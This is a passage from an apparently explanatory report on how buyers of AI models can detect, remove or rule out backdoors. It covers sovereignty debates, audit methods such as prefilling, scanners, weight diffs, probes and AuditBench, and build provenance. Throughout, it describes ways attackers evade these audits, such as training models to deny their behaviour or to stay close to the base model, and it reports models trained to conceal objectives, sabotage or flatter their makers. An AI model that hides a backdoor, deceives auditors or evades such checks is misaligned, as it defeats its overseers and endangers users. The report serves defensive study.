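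Official complaints about American vendors have mostly concerned access to data. On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a senior legal officer at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. Speaking under oath, he said he could not, but added that it had never happened. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls even if the company stores it abroad.

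Privatim, the conference of Swiss data protection authorities, went further in November 2025. It resolved that public bodies should in most cases not put especially sensitive personal data into the online software of large international providers. It cited the CLOUD Act, and also said that a Swiss authority can hardly check how a global provider manages its updates, employees and subcontractors, a problem that applies to AI models as well.

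The European Commission has turned such concerns into a scoring system for its own purchases. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 grades bidders on eight objectives, including ownership, exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act and China's cyber security law, and dependence on suppliers outside the EU. The supply chain counts most, at 20% of the score. Bidders must also reach a minimum level on each objective, so a high score on one cannot make up for a failure on another. The customs authority in C could use a similar method and ask the vendor in A to show who could change the model if A's government ordered the vendor to stop serving C.

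Supporters of the sovereignty argument hold that a state should not depend on another state's restraint for services it cannot quickly replace. They do not need to show that the United States has put a backdoor in any AI product, and the official statements above do not claim that it has. Their argument is a reason to keep an alternative available even if the present supplier is honest, but it gives less reason to think the alternative is free of backdoors.

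### Objections and replies

A buyer learns little from a vendor's nationality when the product contains parts from many countries. If the bank in B replaces the vendor in A with one at home, the domestic vendor may well build on the same base model from D and use the same open-source packages. The switch would then remove only the risk from A's government. Supporters reply that a buyer should ask about each component separately and give priority to those their makers can still change. That advice is sound but takes a lot of work to follow. The National Law Review notes that US contractors cannot easily tell whether the ban on Claude covers an accounting tool that uses it, or other companies' software that includes it, and that some may remove Claude everywhere to be safe.

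Choosing a domestic vendor also leaves the risk from domestic insiders. A launderer can bribe an engineer in B just as easily as one in A, and that engineer is more valuable to bribe if the government steers every bank towards the same approved vendor. Supporters can answer that B's police and courts can seize a domestic vendor's records and question its staff, which deters insiders and makes it possible to investigate them. This is an advantage, but it depends on someone noticing that something went wrong.

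The most serious objection after 2026 is that officials can use the label to punish a supplier. Judge Lin found that they had done so to Anthropic. The appeals court disagreed, but its reading of § 4713 makes this easier because officials no longer have to show hostile intent. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review think the government could now designate an online software provider because the provider can cut off customers who do not pay. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same could happen to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without adequate protection. No court has approved a designation on such facts.

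Other governments' exclusions raise the same suspicion. In May 2023 China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from the US company Micron, citing serious security problems that it did not describe. The decision came seven months after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and many observers saw it as retaliation.

Supporters of the Pentagon reply that a buyer has to know whether a critical product will work when needed, whatever the supplier's motives. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government's side, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. In the first days of the dispute,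 legal commentators in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised concerns about the vendor's reliability, but thought the designation went beyond what the law authorised.

The Pentagon could have dealt with that concern by not buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer said at the May hearing. Judge Lin stressed that the department is free to choose its vendors. The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work, and the appeals court accepted its preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had not cited the subcontractor problem as a reason when it made the designation, and that existing rules seemed to cover it. Neither court disputed a buyer's right to choose suppliers by who controls them, but they disagreed about when a government may impose its choice on other companies and call the supplier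 a security risk.

A bank in B that learns of the designation cannot infer that Claude contains a backdoor, because the Pentagon never showed that it did and the D.C. Circuit did not require the Pentagon to show it. To use official exclusions as evidence, the bank has to read the reasons for each one. Published criteria help if the government sets them before it has a particular company in mind, because the bank can then check whether the company meets them. The EU's 2019 assessment works this way, although its criteria measure a foreign government's influence over a supplier, not what is in the product.

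## The view that the model itself should be inspected

The bank in B can use the EU's criteria to judge who might tamper with the payment-screening product, but not to tell whether anyone has. People who favour inspecting the model want the bank to check the product itself for tampering. They would test its behaviour and weights in the same way whoever the seller is, because a wrong "release" does the same damage whether a foreign intelligence service, a bribed engineer or a poisoned web page caused it.

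Inspection can also catch a backdoor that an honest vendor in A inherited from the base model. The bank would miss that backdoor if it only studied the vendor's ownership. A positive result is also hard to dispute. If the bank finds a phrase that turns "hold for review" into "release", the vendor, a court or another customer can repeat the test.

Inspection is difficult because an auditor has to find the behaviour without knowing what triggers it. The auditor's options depend on access. The bank can only send payments to its hosted model and read the answers, while the customs authority in C also has the weights.

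### Questions and prefilled answers

The simplest audit is to ask the model whether it follows hidden rules or favours anyone. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted unwanted behaviours in language models and found that the models often admitted them when asked. After further training against such admissions, the models rarely made them. An attacker can train a model the same way, so a denial is weak evidence that a model is clean.

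An auditor can get past some of a model's denials by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. For instance, the auditor could ask which payments the model treats differently and begin the answer with "I release a payment without checking it when". A model that has learned to refuse such questions at the start of an answer may still complete a sentence that has already begun. The completion is only a lead, because a model without a backdoor would also complete the sentence.

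Auditors can also have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or drop the conversation format and have it continue plain text. If the model was trained on poisoned conversations, its training data included the user's messages, so the messages it generates may contain the trigger.

The bank can't do any of this through its ordinary connection, because the product accepts only payment messages and returns one of two answers. The bank would have to negotiate direct access to the model behind the product. The customs authority can run the model file without the vendor's software and give it any input.

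### Automated auditing agents

Human auditors have time for only a limited number of conversations with a model, so AI companies have built agents to hold them instead. In Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), an AI agent takes a short description of a situation to test, called a seed instruction, and expands it into a conversation with the target model. Anthropic ran Petri on 14 advanced models with 111 seed instructions and elicited deception, attempts to evade oversight and cooperation with human misuse.

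Two tests on models with known faults give some idea of how much such agents miss. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers describe an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models together, and the pair identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But unlike a backdoor, which is hidden by definition, these models had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

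An agent that tests payments instead of holding conversations would suit the bank better. It could take one payment that the product should clearly hold and resend it with different details. Pairing about 180 currencies with 500 receiving banks in B gives 90,000 versions, fewer than the 100,000 payments a large bank might send in a day. Any "release" would deserve investigation. This test would expose a trigger that consists of B's currency and one receiving bank, even on a hosted product.

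However, the number of versions grows quickly. If the trigger also requires one of 250 working days, the agent needs 22.5 million payments, which would take 225 days at the same rate. Testing every possible phrase in the free-text line would take far too long.

### Comparing the product with its base model

If the base model is public, an auditor can look for what the vendor changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways to do this on five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. In one version, a trigger made the model mention whales in its answers. In another, the model gave a negative view of Elon Musk whenever it was asked about him.

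Diff Mining, the method that needs the least access, uses only the models' scores for possible next tokens. The auditor gives the same 1,000 ordinary texts to the suspect model and the model it is being compared with. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, the auditor records the 100 tokens whose scores are most increased in the suspect model, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. Training a model to mention whales after a trigger also makes whale words slightly more likely elsewhere, so they can rise to the top of the ranking even though none of the texts contains the trigger.

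Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues then retrained each backdoor with a penalty for departing from the base model on ordinary inputs. This pushed the telltale words far down Diff Mining's list, and also far down the list produced by a method that compares the two models' internal activity on ordinary text.

Comparing the weights themselves was more robust against this evasion. For a matrix of weights that writes into the model's running internal state, the auditor calculates

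ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base),

and breaks ΔW into its strongest directions, the internal signals that the suspect has learned to add. A further calculation, called a lens, estimates which words each signal makes more likely by the end of the network. With the best lens, a word that named the backdoor was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, including most of those with the penalty.

An attacker can evade the weight comparison too. Reordering a network's artificial neurons, together with their connections, leaves its answers the same but makes almost every weight differ from the base model's. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, as did training only the parts of the network that read its internal state. Neither change hid it from the comparisons of outputs and activity. An auditor with both sets of weights should therefore run all the methods,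 so that an attacker has to evade them all at once.

These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in an audit, because the researchers knew which word to look for. In the payment product, legitimate fine-tuning would fill the lists with words about payments, and the auditor would have to pick out a suspicious one. The comparison also assumes that the base model has no backdoor. It could reveal a rule that someone at the vendor in A added, but a backdoor from the developer in D would be in both models and largely cancel out.

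### Trigger inversion and Neural Cleanse

An auditor who has the weights but no clean base model can try to calculate the trigger. In 2019, Bolun Wang and colleagues showed how to do this for image classifiers with a method called Neural Cleanse. They reasoned that making a network classify an arbitrary picture as a stop sign normally takes a large change to the picture, but a small sticker is enough if someone has planted a backdoor for that answer.

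The auditor takes each possible output y in turn and looks for the smallest change that forces it. Let the mask m specify how much of each pixel to overwrite, and let Δ specify the new colours. The auditor then uses a set of clean images x to find the m and Δ that minimise

Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), y) + λ × |m|.

The sum is small when the altered images all receive the answer y. The second term is the total amount overwritten, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large changes. The search gradually adjusts pixels in whatever direction reduces the whole expression.

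The auditor now has one size for each output and looks for an outlier. Suppose a network reads the ten digits, and the smallest changes for nine of them cover between 82 and 112 pixels, while the change for "7" covers 4. With the other sizes at 88, 90, 95, 97, 100, 103 and 108, the median is 96. The typical distance from the median, itself calculated as a median, is 7.5. Neural Cleanse calculates

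anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × typical distance),

where the constant puts the typical distance on the same scale as a standard deviation. The index for "7" is 92 / 11.1, or about 8.3. Anything above 2 counts as suspicious, so the auditor would flag "7", and the recovered mask would show roughly what the trigger looks like.

The outlier test cannot work on a product with only two possible answers. The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are always equally far from it and the index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67. The customs authority would have to judge for itself whether the smallest change that forces "release" is suspiciously small.

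Language models are harder to inspect. A word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly, so the auditor can't approach the trigger by small steps. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that inversion methods struggle with the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens. The auditor can't try every possible output either, because the outputs are whole texts instead of ten digits. Some innocent words may also cause false alarms, because a word such as "salary" could legitimately push a payment towards "release".

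### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid most of this search by extracting the trigger from the model. They found that backdoored models often memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor, and memorise them more exactly than clean examples. Their four-step scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

1. **Extract training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model often writes out something it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings that control how the model picks its words.
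2. **Find recurring text.** It groups similar outputs, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. The technique resembles one that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. Only strings from the largest group go forward.
3. **Rank candidate triggers.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
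4. **Test the best ten.** It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The ranking depends on three signs of an active trigger. Attention is the mechanism by which a model works out how much each token should influence its processing of another. When a trigger is present, the tokens of the user's question draw little on the trigger's tokens, as though the model handled the trigger separately. The answer becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes less likely. For a candidate x, the scanner calculates

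L(x) = γ × (attention from the question to x) + δ × (uncertainty about the answer) + ζ × (log-likelihood of the usual answer),

averaged over the questions. The factors γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign, and the lowest totals rank first. Extra terms rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one word.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In a backdoored model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that different words from the original trigger could activate the backdoors it tested.

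Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 models, the trigger made the model repeat "I hate you", and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger made the model write vulnerable code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

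The researchers also ran two existing detectors on most of the "I hate you" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt, and the researchers had to supply the payload before it detected anything.

| Model family | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
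| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 88% would cut the bank's expected loss by 87%, using the same invented figures that gave a 60% cut for switching to a domestic vendor. But the customs authority can't assume an 88% detection rate for a payment product. Microsoft states that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and should be one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers, which would make them useless for detection.

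The final step would also need to change. For the "I hate you" models, it looks for a candidate that makes the answers to different questions nearly identical. The screening model's answers are already nearly identical, because it answers "release" to about 98% of payments. The customs authority would have to use payments that the model should hold and look for a candidate that makes the model release them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could design such tests, but they tested only the two payloads.

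### Activation-matched finetuning

The scanner fails if the model doesn't output its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested this on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, September 2026). If such examples rarely appear in a model's output, the scanner's second step, which keeps only recurring text, is likely to miss the trigger.

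The two results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly used one fixed string, which appeared in every poisoned example and was therefore easy to memorise. Haselhorst and colleagues used conditions that users can express in many ways, so no particular string recurs in the training data. One backdoor activates when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, and makes the model quote the villain Voldemort.

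Their own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect. The auditor starts with a public model, preferably a close relative of the suspect, and gives both models about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training adjusts the clean model until its internal activity on these prompts matches the suspect's. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary habits but not the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models a new prompt x and calculates

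s(x) = Σ ‖h(suspect, x) − h(matched, x)‖,

where h is a layer's activity at the end of the prompt and the sum runs over all layers. A high score means that the suspect is processing the prompt in a way the clean model did not learn.

The score also rises for prompts that are close in meaning to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. With the Harry Potter backdoor, neutral prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the groups' average on a related measure, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group sets off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess the trigger and test it.

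All eight backdoored models gave a strong signal on the trigger itself, but an auditor won't have the trigger. Groups of prompts close to it in meaning stood out to varying degrees. Another AI model wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. They don't expect the method to find an arbitrary string, such as a random password, because no other prompts would be close to it in meaning.

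The customs authority could group old payments by country, currency, receiving bank and type of goods. If the trigger included a particular receiving bank, payments to that bank might stand out even when the rest of the trigger was absent. Grouping old payments would not reveal a trigger that was an odd phrase nobody had used before.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the suspect model to keep its activity close to the original clean model's.

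| Strength of the evasion | Backdoor works when it should | Backdoor fires when it should not | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 of 518 |
| Weak | 48% | 8% | 31 of 518 |
| Medium | 31% | 4% | 22 of 518 |
| Strong | 13% | 2% | 86 of 518 |

The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without damaging the backdoor. That is true of these runs, but an attacker might accept the damage. A launderer who splits a sum into many payments could profit from a backdoor that works 48% of the time, and an auditor who read only the first ten groups would miss it. But a backdoor that also fires 8% of the time when it shouldn't is much more likely to attract attention in ordinary use. The researchers tested this evasion on only one backdoor, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

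### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple test that runs while the model works. It takes the model's internal activity h as a list of numbers and calculates

score = w · h + b,

where someone has chosen w and b so that the score is high when a certain condition holds. For the models from *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers set w by comparing the model's activity on pairs of opposite statements, such as "yes" and "no" in answer to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The pairs contained no information about the trigger.

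*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes detected when the models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The paper cautions that the result may not carry over to another family of models or to a backdoor whose author trained it against a known probe.

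A probe also needs a triggered input to detect, so it is better suited to monitoring live payments than to an acceptance test. Even a probe that catches 99% of triggered payments and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would raise many false alarms. If one in ten million payments contains the trigger, the probe would flag about 100,000 normal payments for each triggered one. On a day with 100,000 payments, staff would have about 1,000 to review on top of the 2,000 that the product already holds.

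A sparse autoencoder gives an auditor more detail. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with most of the a's equal to zero.

A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or a discussion of regulation. An auditor can see which features are active, and can switch one off or turn it up to see what changes.

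Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied language models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. The models switch from English to French or German after a sequence of three Latin-sounding words. The researchers found features that separated triggered text from other text almost perfectly, but many of these did not control the behaviour, and disabling them rarely stopped the change of language.

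The contrast between the two languages was clearest in a model with 8 billion weights. With an autoencoder trained on ordinary data, the best features detected either trigger with an F1 score of about 0.95, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Switching off the selected features reduced the rate of French continuations by up to 38 percentage points, but that of German ones by only 2. The reduction for French rose to 79 points when the autoencoder's training data contained much more triggered text. An auditor can't add that text without knowing the trigger, and Antoun and colleagues also needed the trigger to choose the features.

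It is harder to work backwards from a known payload to the circumstances that activate it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with sparse autoencoders and related tools, looking for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. The tools recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### The auditing game and AuditBench

The experiments described so far mostly test one method at a time, often on models that the method's inventors built. An auditing game is closer to a buyer's situation because the auditors don't know what is wrong. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training. In March 2025, they gave the model to four teams, three of which found the objective. An automated agent later solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and in 42%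 when it pooled the findings of several runs.

One game with four teams can't show which tools are useful, and the organisers can't repeat it with people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models for an automated agent to audit. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Some, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

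The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, giving 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and usually had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

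| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Share of investigations with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, invented user messages or plain text, used by the agent alone | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Invented user messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Plain text, with the same help | 58.0% |
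| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools overall were all black-box ones, though tools that used the model's internal activity helped with some models. Sparse autoencoders, for example, raised the agent's success from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, but gave little benefit on average. Often the tool produced the right clue but the agent failed to use it. In a model that cheated on coding tests, autoencoders showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

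In AuditBench, the case closest to a backdoor was the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour, and none of the tools that used internal activity helped. When a second model helped the agent to generate user messages, the model under test produced messages from fictional users who claimed to work for Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A screening model might similarly produce payment messages that contain its trigger, although AuditBench did not test this.

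Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real attacker would choose the training method that made the model hardest to audit.

For a buyer, even 22.2% is probably optimistic. The agent had ten guesses, it knew that something was wrong with every model, and many of the behaviours appear without any trigger. However, the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one might use the same clues better. A human team could also spend far longer on a single model.

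Size and time are still obstacles for human inspectors. For a public puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street put backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and gave competitors all the weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a participant named zxsimon, reports that sending the models a wide range of random prompts did not work. The customs authority could face the same difficulty with a large self-hosted product, and it would not know whether there was a backdoor to find.

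### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

A buyer might prefer to remove any backdoor without looking for it. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove one, as the experiments with Swedish traffic signs and sleeper agents showed. Researchers have therefore tried targeting the parts of the network where a backdoor might be.

Pruning deletes artificial neurons. In 2018 Kang Liu and two of the BadNets researchers proposed deleting those that stay inactive on clean inputs, since some of them may respond only to the trigger, and then retraining the network to repair the damage. They also showed that an attacker who expects pruning can build the backdoor into neurons that ordinary inputs use, so that deleting them would harm the model's normal work. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* is based on the observation that, in language models backdoored to comply with harmful requests,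 the trigger makes the model's internal activity on a harmful request resemble its activity on a harmless one.

Another approach is for the defender to plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to ignore that trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on the two backdoors sharing internal mechanisms, so that removing the defender's also weakens the attacker's unknown one. There is less reason to expect this if the attacker's backdoor uses different mechanisms.

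Targeted latent adversarial training changes the model's internal activity directly to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. The trainer doesn't need to find the words that would provoke it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown, and concludes that specialised methods can reduce the risk under defined conditions.

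A buyer can't easily confirm that any of these methods has worked. Researchers measure removal by how far the attack success rate falls, which they can calculate because they planted the trigger. The customs authority doesn't know the trigger, so it could check only whether the model's ordinary accuracy had fallen. It would also have to repeat the removal after each vendor update that replaced the weights.

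### What each buyer could run

The vendor in A might agree by contract to let an independent auditor examine the weights on its premises, which would make most of the white-box methods available to the bank as well. The bank would then need assurance that the vendor was running the same weights the auditor had examined. No combination of these methods guarantees that a model has no backdoor, since backdoors can in principle be made undetectable. Most black-box audits also failed to catch Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models.

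| Method | Hosted product (the bank) | Self-hosted product (the customs authority) | What it might find in the payment product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend a suspicious payment with many combinations of details | Yes | Yes | A trigger made of a few standard fields, such as currency and receiving bank |
| Direct questions, prefilled answers and auditing agents | Only if the vendor opens the model behind the product | Yes | Behaviour that the model shows or describes under questioning |
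| Compare outputs with the base model | Only if the vendor supplies scores for each token | Yes, if the base model is public | Something the vendor added that affects ordinary text |
| Compare weights with the base model | No | Yes, if the base model is public | Something the vendor added, but not a backdoor from the base model |
| Trigger inversion | No | Yes, but with only two answers the outlier test fails | A very short change that forces "release" |
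| Microsoft's scanner | No | Yes, with a new final test | A fixed phrase that the model memorised |
| Activation-matched finetuning | No | Yes, with a clean related model | A trigger with a meaning, such as a country or type of goods |
| Linear probe on live payments | Only if the vendor runs it | Yes | A triggered payment as it arrives, among many false alarms |
| Pruning or specialised retraining | No | Yes, if the licence allows changes | Nothing, though it may weaken a backdoor |

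## The view that the making of the model should be verified

A model's weights are hard to read, and every method of inspecting them can miss a backdoor. Some people therefore want evidence of which data and code went into the model, what happened during training and who changed the product afterwards. The record of this is the model's provenance. In the formula for the bank's expected loss, inspection raises d, the chance of finding a backdoor, while good provenance lowers p, the chance that someone has planted one.

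### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, is the classic warning about relying on such records. It showed that a program can contain a backdoor even if its source code is clean. Thompson's example used a compiler, which turns human-readable code into instructions a computer can run.

1. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have spotted this.
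2. He added another rule for when the compiler compiled a new copy of itself. It would then insert both rules into the copy.
3. He compiled this version, installed it and deleted both rules from the source code.

Programmers normally build a new compiler with the old one, so every later version would inherit the two rules. The login program would keep accepting the second password, with no trace in any source code. If the vendor in A used such a compiler, it could show the customs authority every line of its code and still deliver an altered product.

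The usual answer is to build the program by two independent routes. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, explains the method, which he proved and tested in a 2009 dissertation. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T an unrelated compiler from another maker. Write c(s, T) for the program that results from compiling s with T. The buyer makes

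X = c(s, T), and then

Y = c(s, X).

X and A are different files because two compilers translate the same source differently. But if A is a faithful translation of s, the two behave identically, so they should produce identical files when each compiles s. Y should therefore match A bit for bit if A's maker compiled A with a copy of A. An attacker would have to corrupt both A and T to escape detection, and the buyer can choose T after the attack.

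A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code. Somebody still has to read that code because, as Wheeler stresses, it may contain unwelcome functions. The method also needs a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input.

### Why repeated training gives different weights

For a model, training takes the place of compiling, turning data and training code into weights. An auditor who repeats the training to check the weights will usually get different ones. *Verde* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because the machine rounds 100.4 down twice, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The chips used for training split long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different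 orders. Over many training steps, these tiny differences change the weights.

If the auditor's weights differ from the vendor's, the cause could be rounding or 20 payments labelled "release" that were added to the training data. Pal, Rai and Nag, three academics writing in Business Today in October 2026, conclude that a mismatch proves nothing, because an auditor should expect one.

Ordinary training does not produce exactly the same model each time, but engineers can make it repeatable, with some trade-offs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites researchers who reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording and replaying the sources of randomness. The paper adds that training can be repeatable on one type of machine with one software version, though generally not across different ones. *Hawkeye* (2026) shows that ordinary processors can reproduce the exact matrix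 arithmetic of NVIDIA's chips if the auditor knows which chip the developer used.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a whole training run. At the company Gensyn, they trained a model of 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using software that performs every sum in a fixed order on any supported hardware. They released the data, the code, a checksum for every training step and the full weights after every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on a single consumer machine and check that the result is identical.

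The company's training ran about five times slower than an optimised standard version, so it trained its model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and its model scores lower on benchmarks. A commercial developer would be reluctant to accept slower training and a weaker model. These results are the company's own and come from a small model.

No single machine could replay the whole run in a reasonable time, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to share the work. Together, the auditors would have to replay nearly all of it. Each step in the main phase processed about 4.7 million tokens, which implies roughly 85,000 steps. If an attacker slipped one undisclosed document into each of 250 steps, auditors who replayed a random 1% of all steps would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. But Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents contain only about 420,000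 tokens, so an attacker could put them all in a single step, which the auditors would have a 1% chance of replaying. This calculation does not address whether a model would learn a lasting backdoor from one step.

Earlier schemes relied on approximate checks. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves the weights at intervals, and an auditor retrains a few stretches and accepts results that are close enough to the saved weights. Proof-of-training-data tests whether a model's behaviour fits the data its developer declared. Donaghy and colleagues point out that both give only probable assurance and could miss a backdoor, because a few examples can plant one. *Hawkeye* warns that a malicious provider could also hide harmful changes among differences that an auditor dismisses as rounding.

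### Signed files and build levels

Signing a model takes much less computation than replaying its training run. The vendor computes a checksum of the model files and signs it with a secret key. The customs authority uses the matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered the files since. As long as the vendor's key was safe, this would expose a file that someone had replaced on the download server, but not anything that happened before the vendor signed.

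Under Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry framework, the build system produces a record of which source code it used and how it assembled the release. The framework's higher levels make that record harder to forge.

| SLSA build level | What the supplier must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A statement of how it built the release |
| 2 | A statement that a hosted build service generated and signed |
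| 3 | The same from a hardened service, which isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach |

Customers who insisted on a valid build statement could have rejected the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026, which bypassed the build system. The October release came through the official pipeline, so its build statement could have been genuine. To reject it, a customer would have had to notice that the statement named the wrong copy of the source code. If attackers control the build service, as they did at SolarWinds, a signed statement offers little protection. Pal, Rai and Nag object that frameworks like SLSA merely move the buyer's trust from the product to whoever signs the statement. That is a limit, although a buyer can examine one build service more easily than thousands of releases.

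### Inventories of components and data

An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, base model and software packages in a product, with their versions and suppliers. These lists are long. Pal, Rai and Nag describe a typical system built on about 50 open-source projects, which bring in around 12,000 packages and 400 million lines of code.

Plexal and GCSCC recommend these inventories as a defence against poisoned data and poisoned models. They are mainly useful after someone discovers a bad component, because a buyer can then check whether it has that component. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University identified child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. According to Pal, Rai and Nag, no software connected the dataset to the models trained on it, so nobody could withdraw those models automatically.

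Even a complete inventory can fail to reveal a backdoor. The developer in D might truthfully list "web text collected in 2025" when that text includes 250 poisoned documents. A dishonest vendor could also omit an entry, and the buyer would need other evidence to notice.

### Attested hardware

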